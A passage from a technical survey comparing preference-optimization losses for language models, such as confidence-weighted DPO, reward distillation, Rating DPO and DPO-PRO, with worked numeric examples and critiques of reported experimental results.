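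It is hard to tell how much of the gain in the table came from the weights, because CW-DPO also had better labels. Its weak model agreed with human labels on about 64% of pairs, compared with only about 52% for the unweighted method's weak model. Oddly, the unweighted method's labels trained models as well as human labels did despite being barely better than coin flips, so gold reward accuracy may not be very sensitive to label quality. Each source of labels also had its own supervised starting model, so the methods may not have been compared against the same opponent. GPT-4 comparisons offer some independent support for CW-DPO, putting it 2.3 to 2.5 points above the next-best method on average for the largest models.

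Every result comes from a single training run. Afzali and colleagues estimate the variation by splitting the test set into three parts, which doesn't measure how much a second run would differ.

They describe 2p̂ − 1 as a "well-calibrated confidence score" because the formula keeps it between 0 and 1, but that range doesn't show how often the judge is right. A calibrated judge with 64% accuracy would have an average confidence of 0.64 and an average weight of 0.28. Testing the claim would take a reliability diagram. In one of their examples, a pair has a weight of 0.9999 even though the human label favours the response the judge rejected.

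The weights also failed to help when the judge faced unfamiliar responses. In online training of Qwen2.5-3B on the Helpful and Harmless data, using a separate reward model gave a score of 85.3%, while using the weak judge gave 56.3% without weights and 55.1% with them. Afzali and colleagues blame the difference between the responses they trained the judge on and those the policy was now writing. Down-weighting can limit the damage only if the judge becomes less confident when it becomes less accurate.

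Neither geometric DPO nor Confidence-Weighted Preference Optimization appears to have an independent replication so far.

### Weighting or discarding?

Discarding doubtful pairs is a cruder form of weighting, with a weight of 1 above some confidence threshold and 0 below it. Its practical advantage is that it works with unmodified standard DPO software. Afzali and colleagues began with this approach and found that training on only the 30% of pairs with the highest confidence beat training on all of them. The table gives their results on the combined Helpful and Harmless data.

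| Training data | OPT-1.3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels, all pairs | 64.4% | 61.8% |
| Weak-model labels, all pairs | 65.9% | 63.2% |
| Weak-model labels, top 30% | 67.7% | 71.3% |
| Weak-model labels, CW-DPO | 69.9% | 75.2% |

They prefer weighting to filtering because the best threshold differs between datasets and a strict one can leave too little data. On Qwen2.5-7B's Helpful data, CW-DPO scored 70.8%, against 58.7% for the top 30%. But these comparisons are uncertain because the human-label baseline varies within the paper. On the combined data, the same two larger models score 64.4% and 61.8% with human labels in one place, and 71.5% and 71.1% in another. Compared with the higher scores, training on the top 30% of pairs does worse than human labels on OPT-1.3B and equally well on Qwen2.5-7B. The difference between baselines is also larger than most of the differences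 between filtering and weighting.

Results on the skewed Plasma Plan dataset are some evidence against giving uncertain pairs less weight. Although this dataset leaves out the most confident pairs and about half the data, plain DPO's win rate rose from 83.2% to 84.8% and geometric DPO's from 85.5% to 86.9%. Each result comes from one run, so the gains could be chance, but they give no sign that the confident pairs were essential. The geometric-averaging paper suggests that modest confidence often means both responses are good, which can make a pair more informative.

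Doubtful pairs seem harmful in some datasets. *Margin Matching Preference Optimization* (2024) found that plain DPO made a model worse than its supervised starting point on Stanford Human Preferences, a dataset based on Reddit votes. The paper suggests that a small difference in votes may not reflect a real difference in quality. On four topics from the same dataset, Afzali and colleagues report average scores of 53.9% with human labels, 55.8% with unweighted weak-model labels and 56.6% with CW-DPO, so weighting added little.

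Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, suggest keeping the doubtful pairs but changing what the model learns from them. They divided UltraFeedback into three groups by the gap between the two ratings and trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on 5,000 pairs from each. Performance fell as the gap narrowed. Their method, MixDPO, therefore uses DPO only on pairs with a gap of at least 0.5, from the largest gap to the smallest. It then trains on the chosen responses from the remaining 7,387 pairs with ordinary supervised fine-tuning, which raises the probability of a response without comparing it with another. When two good answers have similar ratings, the ratings are weak evidence about which is better, but either answer may still be worth imitating. Pang and colleagues report that MixDPO did better than DPO on three benchmarks scored by language models.

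Another filter removes labels that don't match a second model's. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) dropped pairs whose recorded order disagreed with a separately trained reward model, and DPO results then improved on almost all benchmarks for both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. This filter can catch a mistake the judge made with high confidence, which a filter based on the judge's own confidence would keep, but it misses mistakes that both models share.

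The weights can also come from training. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) uses the same loss as FA-DPO, with a reliability w in place of 1 − ε. It estimates each pair's w together with the policy instead of predicting it from features of the pair. A penalty keeps w at exactly 1 unless the policy contradicts the label clearly enough. In language model experiments with 10% to 30% of labels flipped, the method's win rate did not fall as the flip rate rose.

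Luo and colleagues also prove a limit on any such method. Suppose we know a pair's true reward gap d, and its single label is equally likely to be intact or flipped. Even the best possible guess about whether the label was flipped will be wrong with probability 1 / (1 + exp(|d|)), which is 30% for the running pair (d = 0.85). When the two responses are close in reward, one hard label is therefore weak evidence of its own reliability, so extra information from the judge could be most useful on such pairs.

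## What changes when the policy is given a reward margin to match?

A judge that scores responses can provide extra information about a pair through the reward margin, which is the difference between the two scores. The weighted losses change only how fast the implicit margin h grows, but a reward margin gives h a finite target. Some methods use only the reward margin as the target and ignore the recorded winner, while others use both.

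### Reward distillation

Distillation means training one model to reproduce another's outputs. Fisch and colleagues train the policy to reproduce the score gaps of a reward model. Write d for the reward margin r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂). The reward distillation loss for a pair is

(d − h)².

The loss doesn't require a recorded winner, because swapping the two responses reverses the signs of both d and h. Training can therefore use any pair that the reward model can score, and the reward model can be much larger than the policy. Fisch and colleagues developed the method and a version that uses several reward models, partly to handle preference data with a length bias.

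They prove that the policy with the lowest distillation loss also maximises the RLHF objective for the same reward, for any β above zero. If h equals d on every pair, then β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] − r(x, y) has the same value for every response to a prompt, so the policy is the reference model multiplied by exp(r / β) and a constant for each prompt. This is the RLHF solution. The proof doesn't use the Bradley–Terry model, so the reward can come from any source.

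The theorem requires that the policy be free to take any form, that every reward be finite, and that the reference model give every response some probability. The training data must also cover all prompts and all pairs of responses, which no real dataset does. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, and the data contains only the pair A and B. A policy with the correct odds between A and B has zero loss even if it produces C almost every time. Distillation determines the odds between two responses but, like DPO, does not stop both from losing probability.

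The theorem also guarantees the best policy only for the reward that the policy is trained to match. Fisch and colleagues point out that a real-valued reward model always gives finite margins, which rules out the infinite margins of plain DPO. But a finite margin can still be much too large, especially if the reward model was trained on one hard label per pair.

### Distillation compared with conservative DPO

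If d is the log-odds of the judge's soft label p̂, distillation and conservative DPO have the same minimum. In the running example, where p̂ = 0.7 and β = 0.1, that minimum is at h ≈ 0.85, or 8.5 nats before multiplying by β. The two losses differ in how strongly their gradients push h towards it. The table uses half the squared loss so that the gradient factor for distillation is d − h.

| Implicit margin h | Log-ratio difference (nats) | Conservative DPO factor | Distillation factor |
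|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.85 |
| 0.85 | 8.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2.20 | 22 | −0.20 | −1.35 |
| 4.60 | 46 | −0.29 | −3.75 |

The conservative DPO factor never exceeds 1 in size, but the distillation factor grows in proportion to the error, so a pair with an extreme reward margin can dominate a batch. At the start of training, the factor for a pair with p̂ = 0.99 is 5.4 times as large as the running pair's under distillation, but only 2.5 times as large under conservative DPO.

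Distillation is also more sensitive to small errors in confident labels. Suppose the correct probability is 0.99 but the judge gives 0.999. The log-odds differ by 2.3, and a policy that learned the correct margin would have a half-squared loss of 2.7. Under conservative DPO, its loss would be about 0.007 above the minimum, because the two probabilities are almost equal.

The two losses also give different results when verdicts on similar pairs conflict. In the earlier example of 60 confident verdicts for the long response and 40 doubtful verdicts for the short one, conservative DPO averages the probabilities, which gives the long response a 75% chance of winning, while distillation averages the log-odds, which gives it 84%.

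### Identity preference optimization and its soft form

Identity preference optimization (IPO), from Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, is also a squared loss, but its usual target does not depend on a reward model. For a hard label, the loss is

(L − 1 / (2β))²,

where L is the log-ratio difference of the winner over the loser. At β = 0.1, the target is 5 nats for every pair. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, describe IPO as distillation with a fixed reward gap of 1/2. Fisch and colleagues also call it a special case of distillation, with a reward of 1 for the winner and 0 for the loser. That gap gives a target of 1/β, or 10 nats, so it matches the loss above only if distillation uses twice the β.

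A soft version follows from treating the label as random. Let c = 1 / (2β). The target is c with probability p̂, when y₁ wins, and −c otherwise. The average loss is

p̂(L − c)² + (1 − p̂)(L + c)² = [L − (2p̂ − 1)c]² + a constant.

The minimum is therefore at (2p̂ − 1) / (2β), which is 2 nats for the running pair. Geometric DPO and CW-DPO use the factor 2p̂ − 1 to control the size of the updates. Here, it sets the final distance from the reference model. The next table compares the targets at β = 0.1.

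| Soft label p̂ | Conservative DPO or distillation (nats) | Soft IPO (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| 0.70 | 8.5 | 2.0 |
| 0.90 | 22 | 4.0 |
| 0.99 | 46 | 4.9 |
| 1.00 | Infinite | 5.0 |

The absolute distances depend on β, which practitioners tune separately for each loss, but the target curves have different shapes at any β. Soft IPO's target is linear in p̂ and has a fixed maximum, which limits the effect of an overconfident judge. If the judge gives 0.99 where 0.9 is correct, the IPO target rises by about a fifth, while the log-odds target more than doubles. The drawback is that soft IPO sets similar targets for strong and near-certain preferences.

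Soft IPO also leaves σ(h) uncalibrated as a preference probability. Its final h on the running pair is 0.2, so σ(h) is 0.55, and even complete certainty in the preference would give only 0.62. This isn't an error by IPO's standard, because IPO's objective is to raise the probability of winning, and it doesn't assume that log-odds measure reward.

### Reward-aware Preference Optimization

NVIDIA developed Reward-aware Preference Optimization (RPO) in 2024 to train the language model Nemotron-4 340B. Many rejected responses in the preference data were only slightly worse than the chosen ones. Plain DPO keeps widening the margin on such pairs as if the rejected response were bad, so the policy can unlearn a good answer. NVIDIA's reward model had labelled most of the data, so the reward gap for those pairs was available.

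RPO makes h match η·d, where η sets the reward scale. NVIDIA used η = 1 and measured the mismatch with a KL divergence between two-outcome distributions. With q = σ(η·d), the loss is

q log [q / σ(h)] + (1 − q) log [(1 − q) / σ(−h)].

Only the terms containing h affect training, and together they equal the conservative DPO loss with q as the soft label. Sun and colleagues show the same equivalence and recover plain DPO by setting the target gap to infinity.

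For a pair with a reward gap of 0.1, the target probability is 0.525. RPO's gradient factor starts at 0.025, compared with 0.5 for plain DPO, and reaches zero once the log-probability gap between the two responses has grown by 1 nat relative to the reference model, if β is 0.1. The rejected response therefore becomes only a little less likely relative to the chosen one. Since RPO controls only the log-probability gap, NVIDIA also added a small supervised fine-tuning loss on the chosen responses.

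NVIDIA ran three rounds of RPO after a round of DPO, and most benchmark scores improved. Accuracy on a strict test of instruction following rose from 61.7% to 79.9%. But the RPO stage also used more preference data and more rounds of training than the DPO stage, so these results don't show how much of the improvement came from the loss.

Sun and colleagues, also at NVIDIA, later generalised RPO to allow different distance measures, more than two responses per prompt, and responses generated during training. They also ran a cleaner comparison, in which they treated the Nemotron-4 340B reward model as the true judge. It scored several responses to each of 120,000 chatbot prompts, and each training pair combined the highest-scoring response with a random one. The same reward model then evaluated the trained policies. The table gives win rates over the supervised starting models for offline training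 on pairs.

| Loss | 8B, chatbot prompts | 8B, AlpacaEval | 70B, chatbot prompts | 70B, AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 70.5% | 71.6% | 81.7% | 82.2% |
| RPO, KL distance | 69.1% | 72.8% | 78.7% | 80.9% |
| RPO, squared distance | 63.3% | 62.8% | 72.1% | 73.7% |

For two responses, RPO with the squared distance is reward distillation with a scale factor. It performed clearly worse than the KL version, which fits the concern that large margins dominate a squared loss. The KL version was no better than plain DPO overall, even though the same judge provided its training scores and did the evaluation. Knowing the exact reward gap between two responses apparently added little beyond knowing which one was preferred.

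This test might understate the value of the gap. Sun and colleagues tuned each method and chose checkpoints on validation prompts, so training could stop before plain DPO's margins became extreme. Each winner was also the best of several responses, which probably left fewer close pairs than in an ordinary dataset. The 70B results come from single runs, while the 8B results are averages of three.

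Using four responses per prompt instead of two made no consistent difference. The distance measure also mattered in online training. On chatbot prompts, the 70B policy reached a win rate of 85.7% with the KL distance and 78.5% with the squared distance. In a plotted run, training broke down partway through with the squared distance but stayed stable with the KL distance.

### DPO with an offset

A reward margin can also supplement the recorded winner. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, keep the DPO loss but require the winner to lead by more when its score is much higher. With h as the margin of the recorded winner over the loser, the loss is

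−log σ(h − Δ), where Δ = α · f(score gap).

The function f is increasing, and α controls the strength of the offset. Setting α to 0 gives plain DPO.

The derivation adds Gumbel noise to each response's implicit reward. The winner's noisy reward then exceeds the loser's with probability σ(h), as in the Bradley–Terry model, and exceeds it by more than Δ with probability σ(h − Δ). Minimising the loss maximises this second probability.

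With one label per pair, training keeps increasing the margin h even after it reaches the offset Δ, because the gradient factor, 1 − σ(h − Δ), never reaches zero. The margin therefore still has no finite optimum. In the running example with Δ = 0.85, the factor starts at 0.70, compared with 0.50 for plain DPO and 0.20 for conservative DPO, and it is still 0.50 when h = 0.85. At any given margin, a positive offset makes the factor larger than it would be in plain DPO.

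In their experiments, however, Amini and colleagues used the logarithm of the score gap as the offset, which is negative for gaps below 1. If g is the gap and α is 1, the gradient factor becomes

g / (g + exp(h)).

The factor starts at 0.23 for a gap of 0.3, 0.50 for a gap of 1, and 0.67 for a gap of 2. When h is large, it is roughly g times the plain DPO factor, so the logarithmic offset acts much like a weight on the pair.

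Amini and colleagues first trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews, using a sentiment classifier for the scores. They varied β and identified the runs on the Pareto frontier, where no other run had both a higher reward and a smaller KL divergence from the starting model. With 5,000 and 10,000 training pairs, all the runs on this frontier used the offset method. With 7,500 pairs, 66% did. In a second experiment, they trained GPT-Neo to be less toxic. With 8,000 or 9,000 pairs, plain DPO barely reduced toxicity, while the offset method cut it almost in half. With 10,000 pairs, the gap between the methods was much smaller.

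On the film reviews, the logarithmic offset reached a reward of about 0.8 at a KL divergence of 0.4, while an offset equal to the raw score gap needed a divergence of about 1 to reach the same reward. This may be because the logarithm gives a smaller offset to pairs with similar scores. A larger α generally gave higher rewards but took the policy further from the starting model.

The results were weaker on a task with human scores. Amini and colleagues trained a 6-billion-parameter model on Reddit summaries that people had rated from 1 to 7. At five sampling temperatures, the offset method won 51%, 50%, 62%, 48% and 57% of direct comparisons with plain DPO, according to GPT-4. The test had only 100 prompts, so each figure has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. A one-point difference in ratings gives an offset of log 1 = 0, so the closest pairs had the same loss as in plain DPO.

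### Rating DPO

Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, reach almost the same loss by changing the RLHF objective. They assume that the dataset has a rating r̂ for each response, or at least the gap between the two ratings. To the unknown reward r they add the rating, multiplied by β / β₁. The best policy for the combined reward is

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β + r̂(x, y) / β₁) / Z(x).

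As in the derivation of DPO, Z(x) cancels between the two responses. The reward gap that remains for the recorded label to explain is h − (β / β₁)·d̂, where d̂ is the winner's rating minus the loser's. Putting this gap into the Bradley–Terry model gives the Rating DPO loss,

−log σ(h − (β / β₁)·d̂).

This is DPO with an offset proportional to the rating gap. It is also equivalent to plain DPO with a different reference model, where each response's probability is multiplied by a factor based on its rating, exp(r̂ / β₁). DPO then learns the preference information in the labels that the ratings don't already capture.

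The trust parameter β₁ works inversely. A small value gives the ratings a large influence, and an infinite one gives plain DPO. Viano and colleagues also derive Rating IPO, which replaces the logistic loss with

(h − (β / β₁)·d̂ − 1/2)².

When β₁ = β, this is reward distillation with 1/2 added to the target. The running pair has a rating gap of 0.85, so its final margin would be 1.35.

Adding a rating to a label can count the same evidence twice. Suppose the true preference probability is 0.7, the rating gap correctly matches the true reward gap of 0.85, and the pair has many sampled labels. With β₁ = β, Rating DPO learns 0.85 from the labels and adds 0.85 from the ratings, so σ(h) becomes 0.84 instead of 0.7. If the ratings match the true reward everywhere, the result is the optimal policy for a smaller KL coefficient, ββ₁ / (β + β₁). Viano and colleagues use this smaller coefficient in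 their theorem. At β = β₁ = 0.1, it is 0.05, so comparing Rating DPO with plain DPO at β = 0.1 also compares policies meant to stay at different distances from the reference model.

### The maximum-likelihood version

The maximum-likelihood version of Rating DPO treats the label and the rating gap as two measurements of one reward gap. It assumes that the rating gap equals the true gap plus Gaussian noise with variance V, and that the label and the rating gap are independent once the pair is known. Multiplying their likelihoods and taking the negative logarithm gives

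−log σ(h) + (d̂ − h)² / (2V).

The first term is plain DPO and the second is reward distillation. A larger V means less trust in the ratings, and the loss approaches plain DPO as V becomes very large. On the running pair with V = 1, the terms balance at h ≈ 1.10, above the 0.85 implied by the rating, because the single recorded win still pushes the margin up.

The independence assumption is doubtful when one judge supplies both the label and the ratings. The recorded winner is then usually the response with the higher rating, so the label adds no new evidence. The assumption is more plausible when people choose the winner and a model gives the ratings. This version can also use pairs with only a label or only a rating, while Rating DPO needs both. In one experiment with Mistral-7B, this version beat plain DPO even though only half of the pairs had ratings.

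Ratings can help most when the reward gaps are large. At a reward gap of 5, the worse response wins about one comparison in 150, and at a gap of 8 about one in 3,000. Distinguishing these gaps using hard labels takes thousands of comparisons, but an accurate rating gives the gap at once. Consistent with this, Viano and colleagues' error bound for plain DPO grows exponentially with the largest reward, while their bound for the maximum-likelihood version can grow only polynomially. The bound for Rating DPO depends on the smaller of the error from learning from labels and the error in the ratings, provided that β₁ matches the ratio of the two errors, which is unknown in practice.

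### How the margin losses compared

Viano and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, Zephyr-7B and Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback. Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared the trained models' answers with GPT-4's on AlpacaEval and ArenaHard. Rating DPO did best for all three models on ArenaHard and came second or third on AlpacaEval, where the maximum-likelihood version did best for Mistral and Zephyr and RPO did best for Llama. Plain DPO, IPO and reward distillation did not come first for any model on either benchmark.

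The differences in tuning make the ranking less certain. Viano and colleagues tried five values of each trust parameter on Zephyr-7B and chose the best by its AlpacaEval win rate, so one of the six tests also served for tuning. They kept β = 0.1 and a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ for most methods. The next table shows how much the trust parameter affected the results.

| Rating DPO, β₁ | Win rate | Maximum-likelihood version, V | Win rate |
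|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.7% | 1 | 2.4% |
| 1/10 | 23.4% | 1/10 | 17.7% |
| 1/40 | 17.8% | 1/50 | 19.1% |
| 1/100 | 16.0% | 1/100 | 23.5% |
| 1/125 | 15.2% | 1/200 | 19.6% |

The starting model scored 15.1% before training. The opponent was probably GPT-4. The paper calls these win rates against the reference model, but a model should win about half of its comparisons with itself. At β₁ = 1, Rating DPO adds only a tenth of the rating gap and is close to plain DPO, yet training made the model worse, so the shared learning rate and β may have been a poor choice for plain DPO.

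The maximum-likelihood version won the comparison using V = 1/100, even though its loss at that setting is nearly the same as reward distillation's. The label's gradient factor is at most 1, so it can raise the final margin on a pair by at most V, or 0.01. Viano and colleagues gave reward distillation a learning rate ten times lower because that improved its results, and such differences probably explain more of the gap between the two methods than the DPO term does.

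The RPO baseline may also differ from NVIDIA's method. The paper's formula reverses the order of the two distributions in the KL divergence, which adds a multiplier, σ(h)σ(−h), to the gradient factor. This multiplier is close to zero when the policy is very confident. On the running pair at h = 4.6, the paper's version pulls the margin back with a factor of about 0.04, compared with 0.29 in NVIDIA's version.

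Viano and colleagues retuned the baselines for SmolLM2, a family of much smaller models. RPO and Rating IPO did best at 135 million parameters, while Rating DPO matched them at 360 million and was clearly ahead at 1.7 billion. These results support using rating gaps in small models, but no single margin loss did best at every size. They are also in some tension with Sun and colleagues' finding that RPO did no better than a well-tuned DPO.

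### Converting ratings to log-odds

Most of these losses compare a rating gap with h, which the Bradley–Terry model treats as log-odds, but a gap on a scale from 1 to 10 is in different units. Suppose people prefer the higher-rated response in 70% of the pairs with a two-point gap. The correct margin is the log-odds of 70%, or 0.85, so each point corresponds to about 0.42. Using the raw gap as the target would set the margin to h = 2, which implies an 88% preference and, at β = 0.1, a log-ratio difference of 20 nats instead of 8.5.

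The number of log-odds per point, k, can come from a small set of human-labelled pairs. Fitting the model

p = σ(k · rating gap)

by logistic regression gives one value for the whole scale, much like temperature scaling. But a single k is not always enough. The step from 9 to 10 may mean more than the step from 5 to 6, and a judge may use a wider range of ratings for some kinds of prompt than for others. A table of human preference rates by rating gap would show whether a straight line fits.

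Without human labels, the reward scale becomes a hyperparameter. In reward distillation, multiplying all rewards by a constant has the same effect on the best policy as dividing β by that constant. RPO sets the scale with a separate parameter, η, which also affects how the loss trades off errors on different pairs, because the sigmoid flattens large gaps. In DPO with an offset, α sets the scale.

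In Rating DPO, β₁ has to account for both the units of the ratings and how much to trust them, so a low β₁ could mean that the ratings are very accurate or only that their scale is narrow. The maximum-likelihood version has no separate scale parameter. Changing V makes the policy follow the ratings more or less closely but does not correct their units, so ratings in the wrong units must be converted before training.

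Settings also don't transfer reliably. Amini and colleagues warn that the right scaling of the offset can depend on the task. Viano and colleagues found that the best β₁ was 0.1 on Zephyr-7B but 0.005 on SmolLM2-1.7B, although both used the same kind of ratings. Tuning by win rate evidently does more than choose a conversion from ratings to log-odds, since that conversion depends on the judge and its readers and should not change with the size of the policy.

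## How can training allow for doubt about the judge's numbers?

Most losses that use a judge's number either treat it as correct or scale its influence by one setting for the whole dataset. A more cautious approach is to choose a set of plausible labels or rewards and train the policy to do as well as possible under whichever is worst for it.

Suppose the set of plausible labels for the running pair spans 0.6 to 0.8. For a policy that favours y₁, the least favourable label is 0.6, so the best margin is log (0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41. If the true probability is 0.55, the set is too small and the policy still overstates the preference. If the set is too large, spanning 0.4 to 0.9, a move in either direction could be a mistake, so the best margin is zero and the policy stays at the reference model. Fisch and colleagues recommend the smallest set that contains a reasonable approximation to the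 true reward.

The set also determines which errors training guards against. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a general version that considers changes to the whole distribution of training examples. If KL divergence defines the set, the worst case gives more weight to pairs with a high DPO loss. This can make training worse when labels are wrong, because mislabelled pairs often have a high loss.

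### DPO-PRO

Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health*, argue that a worst case over the whole distribution wastes effort on unlikely prompts and responses. Their method, DPO-PRO, treats the prompts and responses as reliable and doubts only the soft label. For each pair, it considers every probability p that satisfies

(p − p̂)² / [p̂(1 − p̂)] ≤ ρ.

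The left side is the chi-squared divergence between p and p̂, and ρ sets the size of the range. The range extends a distance s on either side of p̂, without going below 0 or above 1, where

s = √(ρ · p̂(1 − p̂)).

This is also the standard error of a vote share from 1/ρ voters, so at ρ = 0.1, DPO-PRO allows about as much doubt as one standard error in a ten-person vote.

For any p in the range, the loss is the conservative DPO loss with p as the soft label. It changes linearly with p, at a rate of −h, so the worst case is always at one end of the range. If the policy favours y₁, the worst case is the lower end, and if it favours y₂, the upper end. Substituting that value gives

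−p̂ log σ(h) − (1 − p̂) log σ(−h) + s · |h|,

provided that the range doesn't reach 0 or 1. DPO-PRO is thus conservative DPO with a penalty on the size of the margin. Kim and colleagues describe the added term as a penalty on overconfidence, which is strongest when the preference signal is weak. The coefficient s is largest at p̂ = 0.5 and shrinks to zero for a certain label, so with hard labels DPO-PRO becomes plain DPO. The extra computation is negligible.

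In the running example with ρ = 0.1, s is 0.145 and the range is about 0.56 to 0.84. Once the margin is positive, the gradient factor is 0.555 − σ(h), which reaches zero at h ≈ 0.22. The odds of y₁ against y₂ rise about ninefold at β = 0.1, compared with 4,800-fold under conservative DPO. The next table shows how the result depends on ρ.

| ρ | Range around 0.7 | Final margin h | Log-ratio difference (nats) | Labels with a final margin of zero |
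|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (conservative DPO) | 0.70 only | 0.85 | 8.5 | 0.50 only |
| 0.008 | 0.66–0.74 | 0.66 | 6.6 | 0.46–0.54 |
| 0.03 | 0.62–0.78 | 0.49 | 4.9 | 0.41–0.59 |
| 0.1 | 0.56–0.84 | 0.22 | 2.2 | 0.35–0.65 |
| 0.3 | 0.45–0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0.26–0.74 |

The width of the range depends on the judge's number, so DPO-PRO offers little protection against confident mistakes. If the judge gives 0.99 to the worse response, the range at ρ = 0.1 is 0.96 to 1, and the policy still learns a margin of about 3.1 in the wrong direction. The penalty also strengthens conservative DPO's pull on the margin towards zero for pairs labelled 0.5.

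### The DPO-PRO experiments

Kim and colleagues first trained Phi-3-mini, a small open model, on UltraFeedback. They took the soft labels of the reward model Eurus-7B as the true preferences and mixed each label with its reverse:

(1 − α)p + α(1 − p).

They compared DPO-PRO with plain DPO and DrDPO, an earlier method that applies the worst case to the whole dataset. The table gives win rates against the dataset's preferred responses, as judged by GPT-4o-mini, and average rewards from Eurus-7B.

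| Method | Win rate, α = 0 | Win rate, α = 0.3 | Win rate, α = 0.6 | Reward, α = 0 | Reward, α = 0.3 | Reward, α = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 43.8% | 36.2% | 27.0% | 877 | 729 | 400 |
| DrDPO | 44.9% | 38.8% | 25.5% | 898 | 754 | 419 |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.008 | 43.2% | 35.2% | 28.8% | 924 | 713 | 447 |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.03 | 41.7% | 33.3% | 29.0% | 913 | 695 | 500 |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 | 40.3% | 33.5% | 28.0% | 781 | 656 | 499 |

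DPO-PRO did better than both baselines at α = 0.6, but this is an odd test of robustness. Every label there lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and favours the wrong response, so a policy does best by learning as little as possible from them. With ρ = 0.1, the DPO-PRO loss at this noise level is lowest at a margin of zero on every pair. At α = 0.3, where the labels are weaker but still favour the right response, all three versions of DPO-PRO scored below both baselines on both measures.

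It is also unclear whether the plain DPO baseline used the soft labels or hard labels derived from them. If it used the soft labels, it was conservative DPO.

The second task came from a maternal health programme run by ARMMAN, a nonprofit in India. Health workers can make only a limited number of calls each week to encourage mothers to stay engaged. A language model turns an instruction such as "prioritise young and low-income mothers" into a reward function, which a planning algorithm uses to decide whom to call. Kim and colleagues used data from the programme to simulate 2,100 mothers and 210 calls a week.

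Kim and colleagues built the training data by having GPT-4o-mini compare the simulated outcomes of pairs of reward functions. They repeated each comparison ten times to estimate the judge's confidence. The dataset contained 9,500 pairs for 190 instructions. They scored the trained models with a human-designed reward function and by having GPT-4o-mini compare their outputs with the preferred functions in the dataset.

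| Method | Reward, no added noise | Reward, α = 0.3 | Win rate, no added noise | Win rate, α = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 5,465 | 5,707 | 15.4% | 13.8% |
| DrDPO | 5,480 | 5,675 | 15.9% | 12.1% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.008 | 5,531 | 5,833 | 14.2% | 14.9% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.03 | 5,558 | 5,791 | 13.5% | 13.5% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 | 5,678 | 5,808 | 17.7% | 14.4% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.3 | 5,797 | 5,905 | 15.7% | 17.8% |

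Every version of DPO-PRO earned more reward than the baselines, but the win rates were mixed. An existing method that has Gemini 2.0 revise its reward functions after repeated simulations had a higher reward (6,073) and win rate (24.8%), but it needed much more computation per instruction.

Adding noise raised the reward for every training method. Kim and colleagues suggest that the original labels were already noisy and that the added noise discouraged overfitting. The mixing formula also supports a simpler explanation. At α = 0.3, every label lies between 0.3 and 0.7, and with ρ = 0.3 the loss on each pair is lowest at a margin of zero. The best results with added noise therefore came from a loss that favours staying at the reference model. The results don't include the starting model's score, so they don't show whether preference training helped.

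A companion workshop paper, *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Verma and colleagues, 2025), reports results on the same task with Llama-3-8B and ρ = 0.1. Without added noise, DPO-PRO won 35.3% of comparisons and plain DPO won 55.0%. At α = 0.3, DPO-PRO won 63.9% and plain DPO won 45.0%. There is no obvious reason why weaker labels would nearly double DPO-PRO's win rate. The dataset has only 190 instructions, so the test set was probably small, and chance may explain much of the change.

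### Pessimistic distillation

Fisch and colleagues apply the same idea to rewards. Reward distillation trains the policy to match one reward model's margins, and their pessimistic version uses a set S of plausible reward models. Its objective is to maximise, over policies π, the smallest value over r in S of

(average r under π) − (average r under π_ref) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Subtracting the reference model's average score removes constant differences between the reward models' scores. The policy must then improve on the reference model even according to the reward model that rates it lowest.

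Suppose two reward models assign margins of 0.85 and 2.2 to the running pair. The worst-case policy uses 0.85, because anything larger would be too much if the first model were right. If the margins are 0.85 and −0.85, any change to the odds is harmful under one of the models, so the worst-case policy is the reference model.

Fisch and colleagues prove that the solution is the RLHF policy for one reward in the set, the one whose policy is closest to the reference model in KL(π_ref ‖ π). However, their proof swaps the order of the maximum and the minimum, which requires the set to include all weighted averages of its members. If the set contains only the two opposed models above, the solution is the RLHF policy for their average, which has a margin of zero, rather than the policy for either model.

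For training, they use the loss

min over i of [average of (dᵢ − h)²] + γ · KL(π_ref ‖ π),

where dᵢ is the margin from reward model i. The policy has to match only the reward model it already fits best, and Fisch and colleagues choose that model separately for each batch. This looks optimistic, but the KL term favours rewards that require little change. With the margins 0.85 and −0.85, however, the distillation part of the loss is lowest at either margin and a small γ won't hold the policy at zero. The training loss is therefore less cautious than the original objective when the reward models disagree about the winner.

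The KL term also makes training somewhat more cautious when there is only one reward model, because the policy can fit a nearby reward that requires less change from the reference model. The term averages over the reference model's responses and penalises the policy for making them unlikely. In the experiments, it reduced the fall in probability of both the preferred and the rejected responses, which matching margins alone does not prevent.

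### Length bias and the five-model ensemble

To test these methods on biased data, Fisch and colleagues used TL;DR, a dataset of summaries of Reddit posts. They trained a reward model on the human preferences, relabelled every pair with it, and treated this "oracle" as the truth in training and evaluation. The oracle preferred the longer summary in 61% of pairs, where "longer" means having at least 10% more tokens.

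They then built seven training sets of 30,000 pairs, in which the longer summary won in 20%, 30%, 40%, 50%, 60%, 70% or 80% of pairs. Each label still agreed with the oracle, but selecting pairs this way created a misleading association between length and quality. For the ensemble, they drew five subsets from each training set, with the longer summary winning in 20%, 40%, 50%, 60% or 80% of pairs, and trained a reward model on each subset. The policies and reward models all started from PaLM 2-XS.

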